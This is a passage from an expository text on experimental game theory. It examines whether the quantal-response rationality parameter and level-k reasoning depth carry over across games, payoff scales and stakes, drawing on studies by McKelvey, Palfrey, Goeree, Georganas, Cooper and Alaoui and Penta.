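The classification was fairly stable. When the researchers estimated the model 16 times, leaving out a different game each time, 63 of the 151 people received the same label every time, and 117 received the same label at least 12 times. The mixture also predicted individual choices in the omitted game almost 90% better than random guessing, compared with less than 80% for a mixture of level-k players alone.

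## Does the rationality parameter carry over from one game to another?

With payoffs in cents, McKelvey and Palfrey's λ is 0.017 for the four-move centipede game, and Goeree and Holt's is 0.135 for a game in which pairs of players choose effort levels. The first 48 periods of Ochs's matching-pennies game give values between 1.6 and 3.3. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that people were at least ninety times more precise in matching pennies than in the centipede game. Such a large difference would be surprising, and part of it comes from the units.

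### The units of λ

In the logit rule, λ multiplies a payoff difference, so its unit is one over the unit of payoff. Bland and Turocy show that multiplying all payoffs in a game by a positive number K leaves the curve of possible QREs unchanged but divides the λ at each point by K. An estimate of 2 with payoffs in cents becomes 200 with payoffs in dollars.

Payoff units can easily cause confusion, as they do in Ochs's data. Turocy (2016) explains in *Doing statistical game theory* that McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents. Because Ochs had used different exchange rates for the two roles, they multiplied row's payoffs by 0.2785 and column's by 1.1141. Their λ of 1.856 for the first 16 periods therefore equals about 0.52 in row's original units but 2.07 in column's.

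A researcher who assumes that both players have the same λ must therefore choose the units in which it is the same. This choice affects the predictions as well as the estimate. In a QRE, row plays U at most 73% of the time if λ is the same in the original units, but at most 62% if it is the same in cents, so the conversion accounts for much of the model's good fit.

### Three ways to put games on one scale

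One solution is to express all payoffs in the same unit of money. This assumes that a cent has the same influence on choices in a game played for pennies as in one played for hundreds of dollars. The conversion can also be unclear. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets. In many experiments, people make ten choices and are paid for only one, picked at random, so an option worth $3.70 might count as $3.70 or as 37 cents.

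Another solution is to rescale each game so that its worst payoff is 0 and its best is 1. This assumes that noise grows in proportion to the stakes, so multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the predicted choices. The scale depends on the two most extreme payoffs, even if players hardly ever reach them.

The choice between these two scales can reverse a comparison between games. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to Ochs's data and to data from two zero-sum games, one by Barry O'Neill with four options for each player and one by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel with five. The last column is calculated from their estimates and the conversions to cents, both of which Turocy gives.

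| | Best minus worst payoff, in 1982 cents | λ, payoffs in cents | λ, payoffs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | 9.1 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 11.4 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 1.1 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Ochs, periods 17–32 | 1.1 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 1.1 | 3.31 | 3.7 |

O'Neill's players look less precise than Ochs's when payoffs are measured in cents, but three to seven times more precise when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rapoport and Boebel's players look by far the least precise in cents, but about as precise as the average for Ochs's game on the 0-to-1 scale.

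Some of these differences could be chance if the data sets were small. Turocy ran 100 simulations of 50 plays each of Rapoport and Boebel's game, with a true λ of 0.25. At least a quarter of the estimates were 0, and another quarter were above 0.75. In the same simulations of Ochs's game, with a true λ of 1.5, the estimates ran from 0 to 5.2. A researcher with so few observations can't tell whether λ differs between two games.

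The third approach is to fit one λ to several games at once and check how much worse it fits than a separate λ for each game. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues describe using the same model for all treatments in an experiment as the norm. This restriction also partly answers Haile and colleagues, whose proof that QRE can match any behavior applies to one game at a time. But if λ differs between games, a common value will describe most of them inaccurately.

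### What happens when the stakes rise

The cleanest test is to change only the size of the payoffs. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber did this with four versions of Ochs's game in an experiment published in 2000. Game B quadruples column's prize in game A, and game C also quadruples row's prizes. Game D lowers row's large prize, the one for U and L.

For a logit QRE, quadrupling everyone's payoffs is the same as quadrupling λ, so play in game C should be much closer to the Nash equilibrium than in game A. The table shows this prediction for λ = 0.6 with payoffs in cents, roughly the value that best fits game A. The observed figures are averages over groups of 12 people at Caltech, with six groups for game A, four each for B and C, and two for D. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of U, then of L.

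| Game | Row's prizes (cents) | Column's prize (cents) | Nash | QRE, λ = 0.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 10 | 50, 10 | 67, 11 | 64, 23 |
| B | 90 and 10 | 40 | 50, 10 | 55, 10 | 63, 25 |
| C | 360 and 40 | 40 | 50, 10 | 55, 10 | 59, 26 |
| D | 40 and 10 | 10 | 50, 20 | 61, 21 | 55, 33 |

Row players responded to their own large prize, choosing U more often in game A than in game D. Raising the column player's prize was predicted to lower the share of U choices by 12 percentage points, but it fell by only one. In the first three games, column players chose L more than twice as often as the predicted 10%, and quadrupling the payoffs brought them no closer to that prediction. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber concluded that the predicted effects of payoff size did not appear in their data.

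We can also compute the λ implied by the average choices of the players in each role, by dividing the log odds of those choices by the payoff difference they faced given the other role's actual play.

| Game | U pays row more than D by | Row's λ | R pays column more than L by | Column's λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.7 cents | 0.046 | 2.8 cents | 0.43 |
| B | 14.5 cents | 0.037 | 10.4 cents | 0.11 |
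| C | 62 cents | 0.006 | 7.4 cents | 0.14 |

When column's prize quadrupled between games A and B, column's λ fell to a quarter. When row's prizes quadrupled between games B and C, the advantage of U rose from 14.5 to 62 cents, but row players chose U slightly less often, and their λ fell to a sixth. If λ, measured with payoffs in cents, were a fixed trait of each person, it would not have changed. Column's noise grew in proportion to the stakes, as a payoff scale from 0 to 1 assumes, and row's grew faster. The λs of the two roles also differed by a factor of nine in game A, although the experimenters recruited both groups of players from the same place.

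McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's explanation was that people differ. This could work because someone who picks at random doesn't respond to higher stakes and someone who nearly always picks the better option has little room to respond, so average choices in a mixed group may hardly change. Models that give each person a separate λ build on this idea, but the idea does not obviously explain why row and column players differ so much.

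### Adding risk aversion

A row player in game A who chooses U usually gets nothing and sometimes gets 90 cents. If people value 90 cents at less than nine times the value of 10 cents, U is less attractive than the calculations above assume. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added this risk aversion to QRE by making x dollars worth x^(1−r) to a player. A player with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and at r = 0.5 quadrupling the money only doubles its value.

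They designed a game to separate this explanation from noise. Payoffs are in cents:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| D | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

U is the safe option for row, and L is the safe option for column. In the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players, row chooses U 53% of the time and column chooses R 53% of the time. Noise alone can't push R below 50% in any QRE in which players choose the better option more often, whatever the value of λ. If column chose R less than half the time, D would be better for row, who would then choose it more than half the time. That would make R better for column, who would choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

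Six groups of 10 to 12 people at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College played the game for ten periods with changing partners. Column players chose R only 35% of the time and favored L in all six groups. QRE without risk aversion does not fit this result at any noise level.

Goeree and colleagues then estimated r and the noise parameter μ, which is one over λ, separately for three sets of data:

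| | r | μ | λ = 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's games | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| The game with safe and risky options | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |

The estimates of r are almost identical, while those of λ differ by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suspect that the variation in λ comes from differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures, such as running sessions by hand or by computer. They tried to make the payoffs comparable, but acknowledge that the right conversion is not obvious when people receive lottery tickets.

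Risk aversion also explains most of the puzzle about payoff size. With r = 0.43, quadrupling all payoffs multiplies the differences in value by only 2.2, so play changes less than it would if people valued money in proportion to the amount. The same r makes 90 cents worth about 3.5 times as much as 10 cents, instead of nine times. Row is therefore indifferent when column plays L 22% of the time instead of 10%, which is close to what column players did in games A, B and C. Noise is still necessary, because without it row would play U half the time in all four games.

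If the largest prize in the four games, $3.60, has a value of 1, the estimates predict that players choose U 66%, 58%, 59% and 60% of the time in games A to D, and L 27%, 25%, 23% and 35% of the time. All eight predictions are within five percentage points of what people did. Predicted play is nearly the same in games B and C, as is actual play.

Goeree and colleagues cite estimates of r of 0.52 from auction experiments, 0.56 from timber auctions and 0.44 from 37 games that people played only once. The people who played the game with safe and risky options also chose between pairs of lotteries with the same four amounts, and these choices gave a lower value of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. So r varies, but its range is narrow compared with that of λ. People also varied considerably in their attitudes to risk. Of the 78 people whom the researchers could classify, 11 sought risk and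 13 were about neutral.

The estimate from Ochs's games is unusual for a different reason. Ochs paid in lottery tickets because a person who maximizes expected utility should be risk-neutral over tickets, whatever their attitude to risk with money. An r of 0.42 suggests either that the procedure failed, as Goeree and colleagues conclude, or that r also captures some other reason for undervaluing a large prize. They tested one such reason, distorted perception of probabilities, on the same data. That model fitted about as well, but it implied that people give small chances too little weight, while studies usually find that they give them too much.

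### Does λ rise with experience?

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, which would raise λ. The evidence in Ochs's data is mixed, since the estimate of λ fell a little between the first two blocks of 16 periods and then doubled in the third. Between the second and third blocks, row's fitted equilibrium probability of playing U stays at 61% while column's probability of playing L falls from 41% to 30%, so the doubling comes almost entirely from the column players. Westveld and Hoff's estimates for the centipede game are firmer evidence of a rise, with λ growing by about 3.4% with each game.

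If λ kept rising, play would end at a Nash equilibrium. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, explains why λ may stop rising before then. People can improve their estimates of what each option pays only while others' behavior stays roughly constant, and it may not stay constant when everyone responds more sharply.

Ochs's game in its original units shows how this works. Suppose players respond through the logit rule to the most recent play, and column's probability of L rises slightly, by ε. Row's probability of U then rises by 5λp(1 − p)ε. This lowers column's probability of L by 2λq(1 − q) times row's change. After one round trip, the original disturbance has been multiplied, apart from its sign, by:

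10λ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

If this number is below 1, disturbances die out and play settles at the QRE, but if it is above 1, they grow and play moves in cycles. The number is 0.48 at λ = 1 and reaches 1 at a λ of about 1.5. Compte hypothesizes that precision starts at zero, rises slowly as long as play is stable, and stops at the first value where play becomes unstable.

With McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs in cents, the limit on the rationality parameter for Ochs's game is about 2.5. At that value, the model predicts that players choose U 62% of the time and L 34%. The observed averages over the first 48 periods were 57% and 35%, so the prediction is good for a model with no estimated parameter. However, the rationality parameter estimated for periods 33 to 48 is above the limit. Compte notes that the limit would be higher if people adjusted more gradually.

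The instability may also arise in games where players don't have to randomize. In one of Compte's examples, each player has four options. The first three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, with 2 points for the winner. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is for both to choose the fourth, which earns them 1 point each. A number θ sets what the first option earns against the fourth.

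- When θ = 0.49, precision can rise without limit, and everyone learns to choose the fourth option.
- When θ = 0.5, precision stops at 3.02, and players choose the fourth option only 43% of the time.
- When θ = 0.9, precision stops at 2.42, and the share falls to 30%.

With θ = 0.9, play would be stable again above a precision of 29. Players who began there could learn the equilibrium, but those who start from random play and improve gradually never get past the unstable range below it. A tiny change in one payoff can thus change the precision that people reach, even if the people themselves are no different.

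Compte rejects the usual practice of fitting one λ to many games for this reason. The λ at which instability begins also changes with the payoff scale, so multiplying all payoffs by the same factor leaves predicted play unchanged. Compte cites McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's results as support, and the small difference between games A and C fits this prediction, but the level of play does not. In game A, instability begins at a λ of about 0.17 with payoffs in cents. At that λ, column is predicted to play L 22% of the time, which matches the observed rate, but row is predicted to play U 88% of the time, compared with 64% observed. The calculation assumes that players are risk-neutral, which Goeree and colleagues' results suggest is wrong.

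In the centipede game, Compte's approach roughly matches the spread of stopping points in two experiments, one by McKelvey and Palfrey and one by Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang. But people stopped earlier than the limit predicts, and earlier than was profitable against the people they faced. Noise alone does not explain why they consistently stopped early.

### A trait, a property of the game, or a leftover?

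The best evidence that λ is a trait of people comes from the lottery choices. Goeree and colleagues estimated r and the noise parameter from those choices, then used the same estimates to predict play in the game with safe and risky options. The prediction came close to the observed averages. Precision did carry over in this case, but the same people did both tasks, the amounts of money were identical, and the researchers used one scale of value for both.

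Outside such conditions, the estimate depends heavily on what else is in the model. For Ochs's games, Goeree and colleagues' μ is 0.66 without risk aversion, 0.47 with distorted probabilities and 0.010 with risk aversion. The same choices therefore give a λ of 1.5, 2.1 or 100. Much of that jump reflects a change in the units of value, but in the centipede game, adding a few altruists to the model roughly doubled λ without changing the units. Anything a model leaves out, including attitudes to risk, concern for others and mistaken beliefs, shows up as noise and lowers λ.

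λ is therefore mostly a leftover, and the amount left over varies with the game and the stakes. This makes an estimate from one game a poor guide to the value in another unless the two have similar payoffs and similar people. The predictions that travel better are those that hold for every λ, such as the direction of the own-payoff effect, together with parameters like r that describe a specific motive.

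## Does a person's level carry over from one game to another?

A level of reasoning is a count of steps, so unlike λ it doesn't depend on the units in which payoffs are measured, which removes one obstacle to comparing games. Levels could carry over in three senses. The least demanding is that the share of people at each level is similar across games, even if different people make up each group. A more demanding sense is that people keep their rank, so that if Ann reasons more deeply than Bob in one game, she also does so in another. The most demanding is that each person stays at the same level in every game. Similar shares are enough to forecast average behavior in a new game, but using people's choices in one game to predict who will reason deeply in another requires at least stable ranks.

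### The average level in a population

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average level in the cognitive hierarchy model, for 24 sets of beauty-contest data. The median was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 also described play in many other games. Requiring a single τ for all their games worsened the fit only a little. For τ between 1 and 2, the table gives the share of players at each level implied by the Poisson formula and the average guess the model predicts in a beauty contest with p = 2/3.

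| τ | Level-0 | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 and above | Predicted average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% | 38 |
| 1.61 | 20% | 32% | 26% | 22% | 33 |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 27% | 32% | 30 |

Nagel's players guessed 36.7 on average, which fits a τ slightly above 1. The readers who entered the newspaper contests averaged between 18.9 and 25.5, which requires a τ above 2. Camerer and colleagues found higher τ values among more educated people, in simpler games, and when people had to state their beliefs about their opponents.

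Levels 1 and 2 together make up 54% to 58% of the population in every row, so in this model any τ between 1 and 2 implies that more than half of people are at one of these levels. Researchers who estimated the shares without the Poisson formula also put most people there, but they disagree about which level is more common. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assigned about twice as many people to level-1 as to level-2, while Stahl and Wilson (1994) put about a quarter of people at level-1, half at level-2 and a quarter at the Nash equilibrium.

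### One person, two kinds of game

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether individuals have the same level in different games. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play four "undercutting games", which they invented for the study, and six two-person guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford used.

In the first undercutting game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If the other player picks 4 or lower, a player wins $10 from them by picking exactly one less. If the other player picks 5, 6 or 7, the winning choice is 4. A level-1 player expects the opponent to pick at random and so picks 4, which beats three numbers, loses only to 3 and earns $2.86 on average. No other choice earns more than zero on average. A level-2 player therefore picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further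 picks 1. Both players picking 1 is the only Nash equilibrium.

The students received no feedback and could go back and change earlier choices. The researchers estimated one level for each student from the undercutting games and another from the guessing games, closely following Costa-Gomes and Crawford's method. The possible types were levels 0 to 3 and a type that plays the Nash equilibrium.

The table converts the results into numbers of students:

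| Undercutting games | Guessing: level-0 | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Nash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Level-1 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 33 |
| Level-2 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Level-3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Nash | 0 | 23 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 41 |
| Total | 2 | 58 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 116 |

Twenty-nine students (25%) had the same level in both families. If the two levels were unrelated, about 32 would match by chance, given how many students were at each level in each family. Georganas and colleagues weight each level by its average frequency in the two families, so they report 27.3% against an expected 29.4%. By either calculation, knowing a student's level in one family did not help predict it in the other.

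Students' ranks did not carry over from one family of games to the other either. Of all possible pairs of students, 22.7% kept their order, 25.0% reversed it, and the rest tied in at least one family. Simulations with random levels produced an excess of reversals this large only about 2% of the time, so ranks were, if anything, slightly reversed.

Before the games, the students also took five short tests: an intelligence test, a test of memory for strings of digits, a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, three questions whose intuitive answers are wrong (the Cognitive Reflection Test), and a bidding problem in which the best offer is zero. In the undercutting games, only scores on the emotion test differed significantly between levels (p = 0.015). Students at levels 0 and 1 scored lower, perhaps because people who find it hard to read others also find it hard to predict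 them. In the guessing games, only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test differed significantly (p = 0.010), and students at level 2 scored higher than those at level 3 or the Nash equilibrium.

No test predicted levels in both families, and neither p-value is below 0.005, the threshold in a standard correction for ten comparisons. The Cognitive Reflection Test was also the only one that predicted earnings. Level-2 players earned the most, because most of their opponents were level-1. The test may therefore identify people who choose well by any method, and the estimation then labels them level-2.

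### Levels within one family

People were more consistent when the games resembled each other. Georganas and colleagues also assigned each student a separate level in each game, and did the same for Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 guessing games. The last column shows the ratio of pairs of people whose order by level reversed between two games to pairs whose order stayed the same. This ratio would be 1 if levels were random. If each person's level were constant, it would be about 0.09 rather than zero, because some people who choose at random would look like higher-level players by luck.

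| | Same level in two games | Expected by chance | Reversed pairs per preserved pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Guessing games, Ohio State | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| Guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford | 41.9% | 32.3% | 0.55 |

In the undercutting games, 39% of students had the same level in all four games. In the guessing games, 6% had the same level in all six.

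Georganas and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the difference between the two sets of guessing games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants read 19 screens of instructions and had to pass a test on finding best responses, both their own and their partners', before they could take part. The Ohio students read five pages and took no such test. Step-by-step reasoning may be one of several ways people approach a game. Practice in finding best responses, or a small table of payoffs, may prompt them to use it.

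The shares of the levels also varied much more in the guessing games than in the undercutting games. Level-1 players made up 28% to 33% of students in the four undercutting games, but 37% to 71% in the Ohio guessing games and 22% to 74% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's. In one Ohio game, 43% of students counted as level-0, because many guessed in the upper half of the range while every level's prediction lay in the lower half. The similar distributions that researchers find by pooling many games can therefore hide large differences between single games.

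The estimation method itself produces some of the similarity in levels across games. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess anywhere in a range, so a moderate miss lowers the expected payoff only a little, and the logit rule gives a fair probability to a wide band of guesses. Higher levels expect one exact guess from the partner, so the rule gives a high probability only to a narrow band. If people guessed at random, the method would therefore label many of them level-1. The Nash guess often lies at an end of the permitted range, where errors can go in only one direction, which almost doubles the probability of nearby guesses. In the Ohio guessing games, 90 of the 116 students were classified as level-1 or Nash.

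Other evidence for stable levels comes mostly from similar games. Stahl and Wilson (1995) estimated people's types from nine matrix games and checked them against three more. They classified 35 of 48 people as stable, but their standard was lenient. A person passed if their original type had a probability of at least 15% based on the three new games. If five types were equally common and the new games were uninformative, each type would have a probability of 20%, and everyone would pass.

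In *Cognitive Hierarchy* (2005), by Chong, Camerer and Ho, participants played 22 games whose equilibria require players to randomize. The paper reports that people who took more steps of thinking also took longer to decide. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that people's average level in the first half of the games explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. Average levels rose between the halves, so people's ranks were more stable than their levels.

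De Sousa, Hollard and Terracol found in 2012 that people who played ten beauty contests without apparent strategic thought were also more likely to play the 11–20 game that way. Whether someone thinks about the opponent at all may carry over between games more easily than the exact number of steps of reasoning they use.

### How errors can hide a stable trait

Two estimates of a person's level can be weakly linked even if the level itself never changes, because each estimate can be wrong. Suppose half of a population is always level-1, half is always level-2, and each estimate is independently right 90% of the time. Two estimates for the same person then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases.

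| First estimate right | Second estimate right | Estimates agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | 0.16 |

Nobody in this population ever changes level, yet the correlation in the last row is so low that a study of 116 people would fail to detect it more often than not. The same thing could have happened in the Ohio experiment, where levels were fairly repeatable in the undercutting games but hardly repeatable in the guessing games.

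If random error alone explained the instability, however, estimates based on several games should be more stable. Georganas and colleagues tested this. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, reversals of rank became much rarer when they used more games for each estimate, though they were still more common than they would be if levels were constant. In the Ohio guessing games, using more games did not make reversals rarer. Measurement error therefore explains some of the instability in the older data, but it is a less convincing explanation of the Ohio results.

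A wrong assumption about level-0 has a different effect. Suppose each of four people takes as many steps in a beauty contest with p = 2/3 as in the 11–20 game. In the beauty contest, two start from 50 and two from 75, but the researcher assumes that everyone starts from 50. In the 11–20 game, all four start from 20.

| | True level | Starting point | Guess | Estimated level, beauty contest | Estimated level, 11–20 game |
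|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 50 | 33.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 50 | 22.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 2 | 75 | 33.3 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation between the two estimates is 0.71 instead of 1, and only Ann and Cara appear to keep their level. If all four had started from 75, the beauty-contest estimates would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, so nobody would appear to keep their level, but the correlation would be 1. A mistaken starting point therefore hides constant levels but not constant ranks if everyone shares it, and hides both if it differs between people. The undercutting games guard against the shared mistake because changing the assumed level-0 moves everyone's estimated level by the same amount.

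### Keeping beliefs about others fixed

People may also change their level deliberately. Someone who can reason four steps ahead may take only two if that seems enough to stay ahead of the opponent, and people may have different expectations of their opponents in different games. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024, *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*) addressed this by comparing games so alike that people have little reason to change their beliefs about others.

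In the working-paper version, 224 students at the University of Valencia played 20 games, grouped into five classes of four, without feedback. In every game, both players chose a multiple of 10 from 110 to 200. Each player had a payoff parameter of 20 or 80, which affected only that player's payoff. The four games in a class differed only in the two players' parameters.

In one class of games, based on the effort games of Goeree and Holt, each player earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost of 20% or 80% of their own effort. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random, and so responds only to their own cost. A level-2 player tries to match a level-1 partner, whose choice depends on the partner's cost, and so responds only to the partner's cost. The table also includes a level-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, who expects 40% of partners to choose at random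 and 60% to be level-1.

| Own cost | Partner's cost | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-2, cognitive hierarchy | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 180–190 | 180–190 | 190 | 178 |
| 20% | 80% | 180–190 | 120–130 | 150–160 | 164 |
| 80% | 20% | 120–130 | 180–190 | 150–160 | 142 |
| 80% | 80% | 120–130 | 120–130 | 120 | 135 |

The averages respond more to a player's own cost than to the partner's, which would fit a population with many level-1 players and fewer at level-2, but individual choices do not fit that description. Cooper and colleagues called a person strongly consistent with level-1 in a class of games if the person responded as predicted both times their own parameter changed and did not respond either time the other player's changed. In each of the three classes suited to this test, between 16% and 22% of students met this standard, and at most 4% met the matching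 standard for level-2. Only one of the 224 students was strongly consistent with level-1 in all three classes, and none was with level-2. Most students responded to both parameters.

Confusion does not seem to be the reason, because the students rarely chose options that were bad whatever the opponent did, even in the last two classes. But a player can fail the test without ever changing level, as the cognitive-hierarchy player in the table would, because that player responds to both costs. The students also received the four payoff tables of each class together, which may have encouraged them to react to every difference between the tables.

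Cooper and colleagues therefore also estimated a mixture model with logit errors. It includes people who keep one level throughout, people who draw a new level for each class of games, and people who draw a new level for every game. The researchers could have simply estimated each person's level separately in each of the five classes and compared the results. But even if each estimate were 90% accurate, all five would be right for only 59% of people, and the other 41% would look inconsistent without having changed level.

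| | Baseline model | With cognitive-hierarchy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| One level in all 20 games | 11% | 9% |
| New level for each class | 46% | 63% |
| New level for each game | 43% | 28% |

When the model allows for noise, 57% of people keep the same level within a class of games, far more than in the direct test. The share rises to 72% if level-2 players have cognitive-hierarchy beliefs. Changing beliefs about opponents could explain why some people switch levels only between classes, but they are a much less likely explanation for switches within a class. The estimated share of people who keep one level in all 20 games stayed near 10% or lower when the model included level-3 players or let level-0 players favor safe options. A model in which nobody kept one level throughout fitted almost as well.

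Data from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games also suggest that a person may not reason the same way in every game. Brendan Kline reanalyzed the data with a model that lets one person use several rules, and found that the most common type of person did so.

Ignoring changes of level also distorts estimates of noise. When Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which each person keeps one level, the estimated λ fell from 0.175 to 0.076, because the model had to treat each change of level as an error. The fixed-level model also put 74% of people at level-1, while the model that allows changes put 60% of choices there.

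The changes are not arbitrary, since students took more steps of reasoning when doing so promised a larger gain. Students with higher scores on a test of reasoning with visual patterns tended to use higher levels, but they were about as likely as others to change level. The estimated probability of changing was 87% for someone who answered 13 of the 15 questions correctly and 94% for someone who answered 9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

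Average behavior can still be predicted even when individuals' levels change from game to game. The researchers estimated one model with fixed levels and one with changing levels on four classes of games, then used each to predict behavior in the fifth. In that class, players set prices, and the player with the higher price received only a percentage of the lower price.

| Own percentage | Other player's percentage | Observed average price | Forecast, fixed levels | Forecast, changing levels |
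|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 131.0 | 131.3 | 129.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 133.3 | 133.2 | 133.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 157.2 | 161.6 | 161.3 |
| 80% | 80% | 164.1 | 163.0 | 164.7 |

Both forecasts come within five points of the observed averages, and the model that wrongly assumes fixed levels does about as well as the other. Who is at which level doesn't matter for forecasting averages, as long as the shares of the levels are similar from one class to the next, as they were in these games. In the Ohio guessing games, where the share of level-1 players nearly doubled between games, the same method would probably have done worse.

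## Is a low level a limit of ability or a belief about others?

Someone who guesses 33 in a beauty contest may be unable to think any further, or may see the whole chain of reasoning but expect the others to guess at random. The guess should change with the opponents if it reflects a belief about them, but not if it reflects a limit of ability. Dependence on beliefs might be one reason levels carry over so poorly from one game to another.

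### The cost and value of another step

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, proposed a model that allows for both explanations. A player in the model keeps reasoning until the cost of the next step exceeds its value. The cost reflects how hard the player finds the game, and the value depends on the payoffs. The number of steps taken is the player's cognitive bound.

Alaoui and Penta apply the model to a version of the 11–20 game in which players who pick the same number each get 10 extra tokens, so the chain of best responses ends at 11 instead of returning to 20. One way to measure the value of a step is the most a player could gain by changing her current choice, across all the choices her opponent might make. If Ann currently favors 20 and the bonus for undercutting is 20 tokens, she would gain most if her opponent picked 19. Switching to 18 would then earn her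 38 tokens instead of 20, so the first step has a value of 18. The table gives this value for each step, along with invented costs for Ann.

| Step | Ann's cost | Value, bonus of 20 | Value, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 40 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| 5 | 100 | 23 | 83 |

Ann stops after two steps when the bonus is 20 and after four when it is 80. Perhaps she would see the pattern after a fifth step and reach 11 with no further effort, but she can't know that before taking the step, so it doesn't help her.

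Her choice also depends on what she thinks of her opponent. Suppose she has taken four steps. If she thinks Bob can take only one, she expects him to pick 19 and picks 18, which looks like level-2. If she thinks Bob is better at this than she is, she can't picture him reasoning beyond what she has worked out, so she expects 17 and picks 16, and her choice reveals her bound. She may also consider what Bob thinks of her. If she believes Bob can take three steps but expects her to take only one, she expects him to pick 18 and picks 17.

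### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on 120 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who received no feedback during the experiment. In half of the sessions, they separated mathematics and science students from humanities students. In the other half, they divided students by their score on a test of logic and game theory and told each student whether their score was high or low. In the table, group I is the science students and high scorers, and group II is the humanities students and low scorers. Both groups seem to have expected deeper reasoning from group I.

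Students played against their own group and against the other group. They also played against a number that a student from the other group had picked when playing within that group, so the choice was not a reaction to the label of the student now facing it.

| | Average choice, bonus of 20 | Average choice, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Group I against group I | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Group I against group II | 17.7 | 17.1 |
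| Group I against a number picked within group II | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Group II against group II | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Group II against group I | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Group II against a number picked within group I | 16.9 | 15.5 |

Raising the bonus lowered the average in all six rows, and every change was statistically significant. In five of the rows, the most common choices moved from levels 1 and 2 to levels 2 and 3. Changing the opponent had less effect. With the smaller bonus, group I students chose higher numbers against group II than against each other, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The difference was larger and clearly significant when the group II opponent had been playing against others in group II. Group II students chose much the same numbers against everyone, and with the larger bonus neither group showed a clear pattern across opponents.

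Some results in the table are hard to interpret as depth of reasoning. Group II chose lower numbers than group I in every condition, which would make the students everyone expected to reason less the deeper thinkers. With the larger bonus, group II's averages are also close to 15.5, the average of a random pick from 11 to 20, though random picking would not make 17 and 18 the most common choices.

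A larger bonus can also lower choices without extra thought. Suppose Ann expects opponents to pick 20 with probability 15%, 19 with 20%, 18 with 25%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 10% each. With a bonus of 20, her best choice is 18, which earns 24.5 tokens on average, compared with 24 for 17. With a bonus of 80, choosing 17 earns 39 on average and choosing 18 earns 36.5. She picks a lower number although her beliefs haven't changed, because the token she gives up matters less relative to the larger bonus.

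*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) reports an experiment that partly avoids this problem. The 60 new students were given no labels, and at first only the student's own bonus was raised. Her opponent's number came from a game where both players had the smaller bonus. Choices fell (p = 0.054), and they fell by another 0.55 on average when the opponent's bonus was large too (p = 0.023). The student's own payoffs were the same in both conditions, so the second fall must come from what she expected of an opponent with more at stake.

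### Teaching people the answer

In the same paper, Alaoui and Penta tested whether people were at the limit of their ability by teaching 80 of the original students how perfectly rational players would reason down to 11. The students then played again, with the smaller bonus, against people who had not had the lesson. The lesson would give a student no reason to change if she had picked 18 only because she expected others to pick 19, but she might now pick a lower number if she had picked 18 because she hadn't reasoned further.

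| Student | Opponent | Change in average choice after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | Group I | −0.71 |
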